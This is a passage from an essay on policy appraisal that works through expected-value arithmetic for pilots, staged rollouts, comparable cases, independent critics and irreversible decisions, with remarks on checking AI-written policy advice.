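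These calculations depend on accurate estimates. If the department's programmes have usually delivered three-quarters of the benefits it forecast, the $180 million becomes $135 million. The break-even probability rises to 74%, and even the good pilot loses $1 million on average. Real programmes also tend to work only partly, or only for some people. The Green Book tells officials not to decide on a single summary figure, because some costs and benefits have no price and it matters who receives them. It is still useful for an overseer to write down an estimate such as "50%", because other people can then ask where it came from.

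### Objections to asking for more evidence

One objection is that delay harms people, such as those in Britain waiting for compensation over contaminated blood. An overseer can weigh this harm when deciding whether to wait, and if it is large enough, acting at once will be the better choice.

Some policies don't need the usual proof that they work. Compensation meets an obligation when the money arrives, so the government doesn't need to trial its effects. It does need to know that payments will reach people, but it can learn this while paying the first few hundred claims. Under the Green Book, officials should also count the costs of carrying on as before, and match the effort of an appraisal to the proposal's size, cost, complexity and risk. A new wording for a reminder letter might need only an hour's checking.

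Another objection is that human advice seldom meets this standard. That is true even where rules require it. In August 2025, the civil service's chief operating officer wrote to the heads of all major projects to remind them that they must evaluate their programmes robustly, according to a UK government (2026) progress report on the projects.

The standard of evidence should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or an AI wrote the advice. Suppose an AI-written plan has a 50% chance of working and a consultant's plan for the same price has a 40% chance. An office that demanded proof only from the AI might adopt the worse plan. But AI does give offices more to check, because one official can request fifty memos in a day, far more than anyone could test with pilot programmes. AI also reduces the work of checking, because it can draft the list of support factors, the survey questions and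 the plan for the pilot.

The hardest objection to asking for a pilot is that some policies cannot be piloted. A country cannot test a new constitution in a tenth of its courts. A government facing a flood has to act within hours, and a diplomat gets one chance to make a first offer. The simpler checks still apply, though in a crisis the office may have time for only a few phone calls. Reversible steps, comparable cases and independent critics can partly make up for the lack of a pilot.

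Reversible steps let a government learn while it acts. Suppose the government starts the $100 million programme straight away but spends only $20 million before a review that is as accurate as the pilot. If it stops then, it gets nothing for its $20 million. The expected gain is $12 million:

- 40% of the time, the programme works and continues, which adds 0.4 × 80 = 32.
- 10% of the time, it would have worked but the government stops it, which costs 0.1 × 20 = 2.
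- 40% of the time, it fails and the government stops it, which costs 0.4 × 20 = 8.
- 10% of the time, it fails but continues, which costs 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Starting in stages has a lower expected benefit than the pilot's $17 million, but it avoids the delay. It is the better choice if waiting for the pilot would reduce the benefits by more than $12.5 million.

An emergency law can expire after ninety days unless the legislature renews it, and two governments can agree a short ceasefire before they negotiate a treaty. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Test, Learn, and Grow* describes a British programme that is trying a related approach to public services, starting small and adapting as staff learn. For choices that are hard to undo, the Green Book suggests mapping the later decisions that each option would leave open. It also warns that estimating probabilities can make such an analysis look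 more accurate than it is.

Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A diplomat can withdraw an offer, but the other side now knows how far the government was willing to go. Kenya's government hired 18,000 teachers on two-year contracts, but made the jobs permanent before the contracts ended.

An overseer can use comparable cases to estimate a reform's chance of success. If eight of twenty similar reforms elsewhere achieved their main aim, the overseer might start at 40% and then ask whether there is good reason to go higher. Somebody should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out, because an adviser who already favours the reform can easily find ones that succeeded. An LLM can search for cases quickly, but it may miss failures that nobody wrote about.

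Past cases are less informative when an opponent can adapt. Al-Ubaydli and List give the example of the Maginot Line, the French border defences designed from experience of the First World War. In 1940 Germany invaded through Belgium instead. The example simplifies the history, since French commanders did expect an attack through Belgium, but it still illustrates the danger of assuming that an enemy will fight the same way again.

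Independent critics can look for such responses. They should have access to all the evidence and no stake in the decision, and someone other than the plan's author should choose them. At least one should know the country or institution firsthand. The most useful thing they can produce is a short list of early signs that the plan is failing. An LLM can serve as an additional critic, preferably from a different company than the model that wrote the plan, because LLMs may favour their own writing.

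A policy that cannot be undone should also meet a higher standard. If the $100 million programme failed and cost another $100 million to reverse, it would need a 71% chance of success to break even, compared with 56% if the government could simply stop. The evidence from critics and comparable cases may not show that a new constitution is that likely to succeed. The drafters could then put the least certain provisions into ordinary laws, which a later parliament can change more easily.
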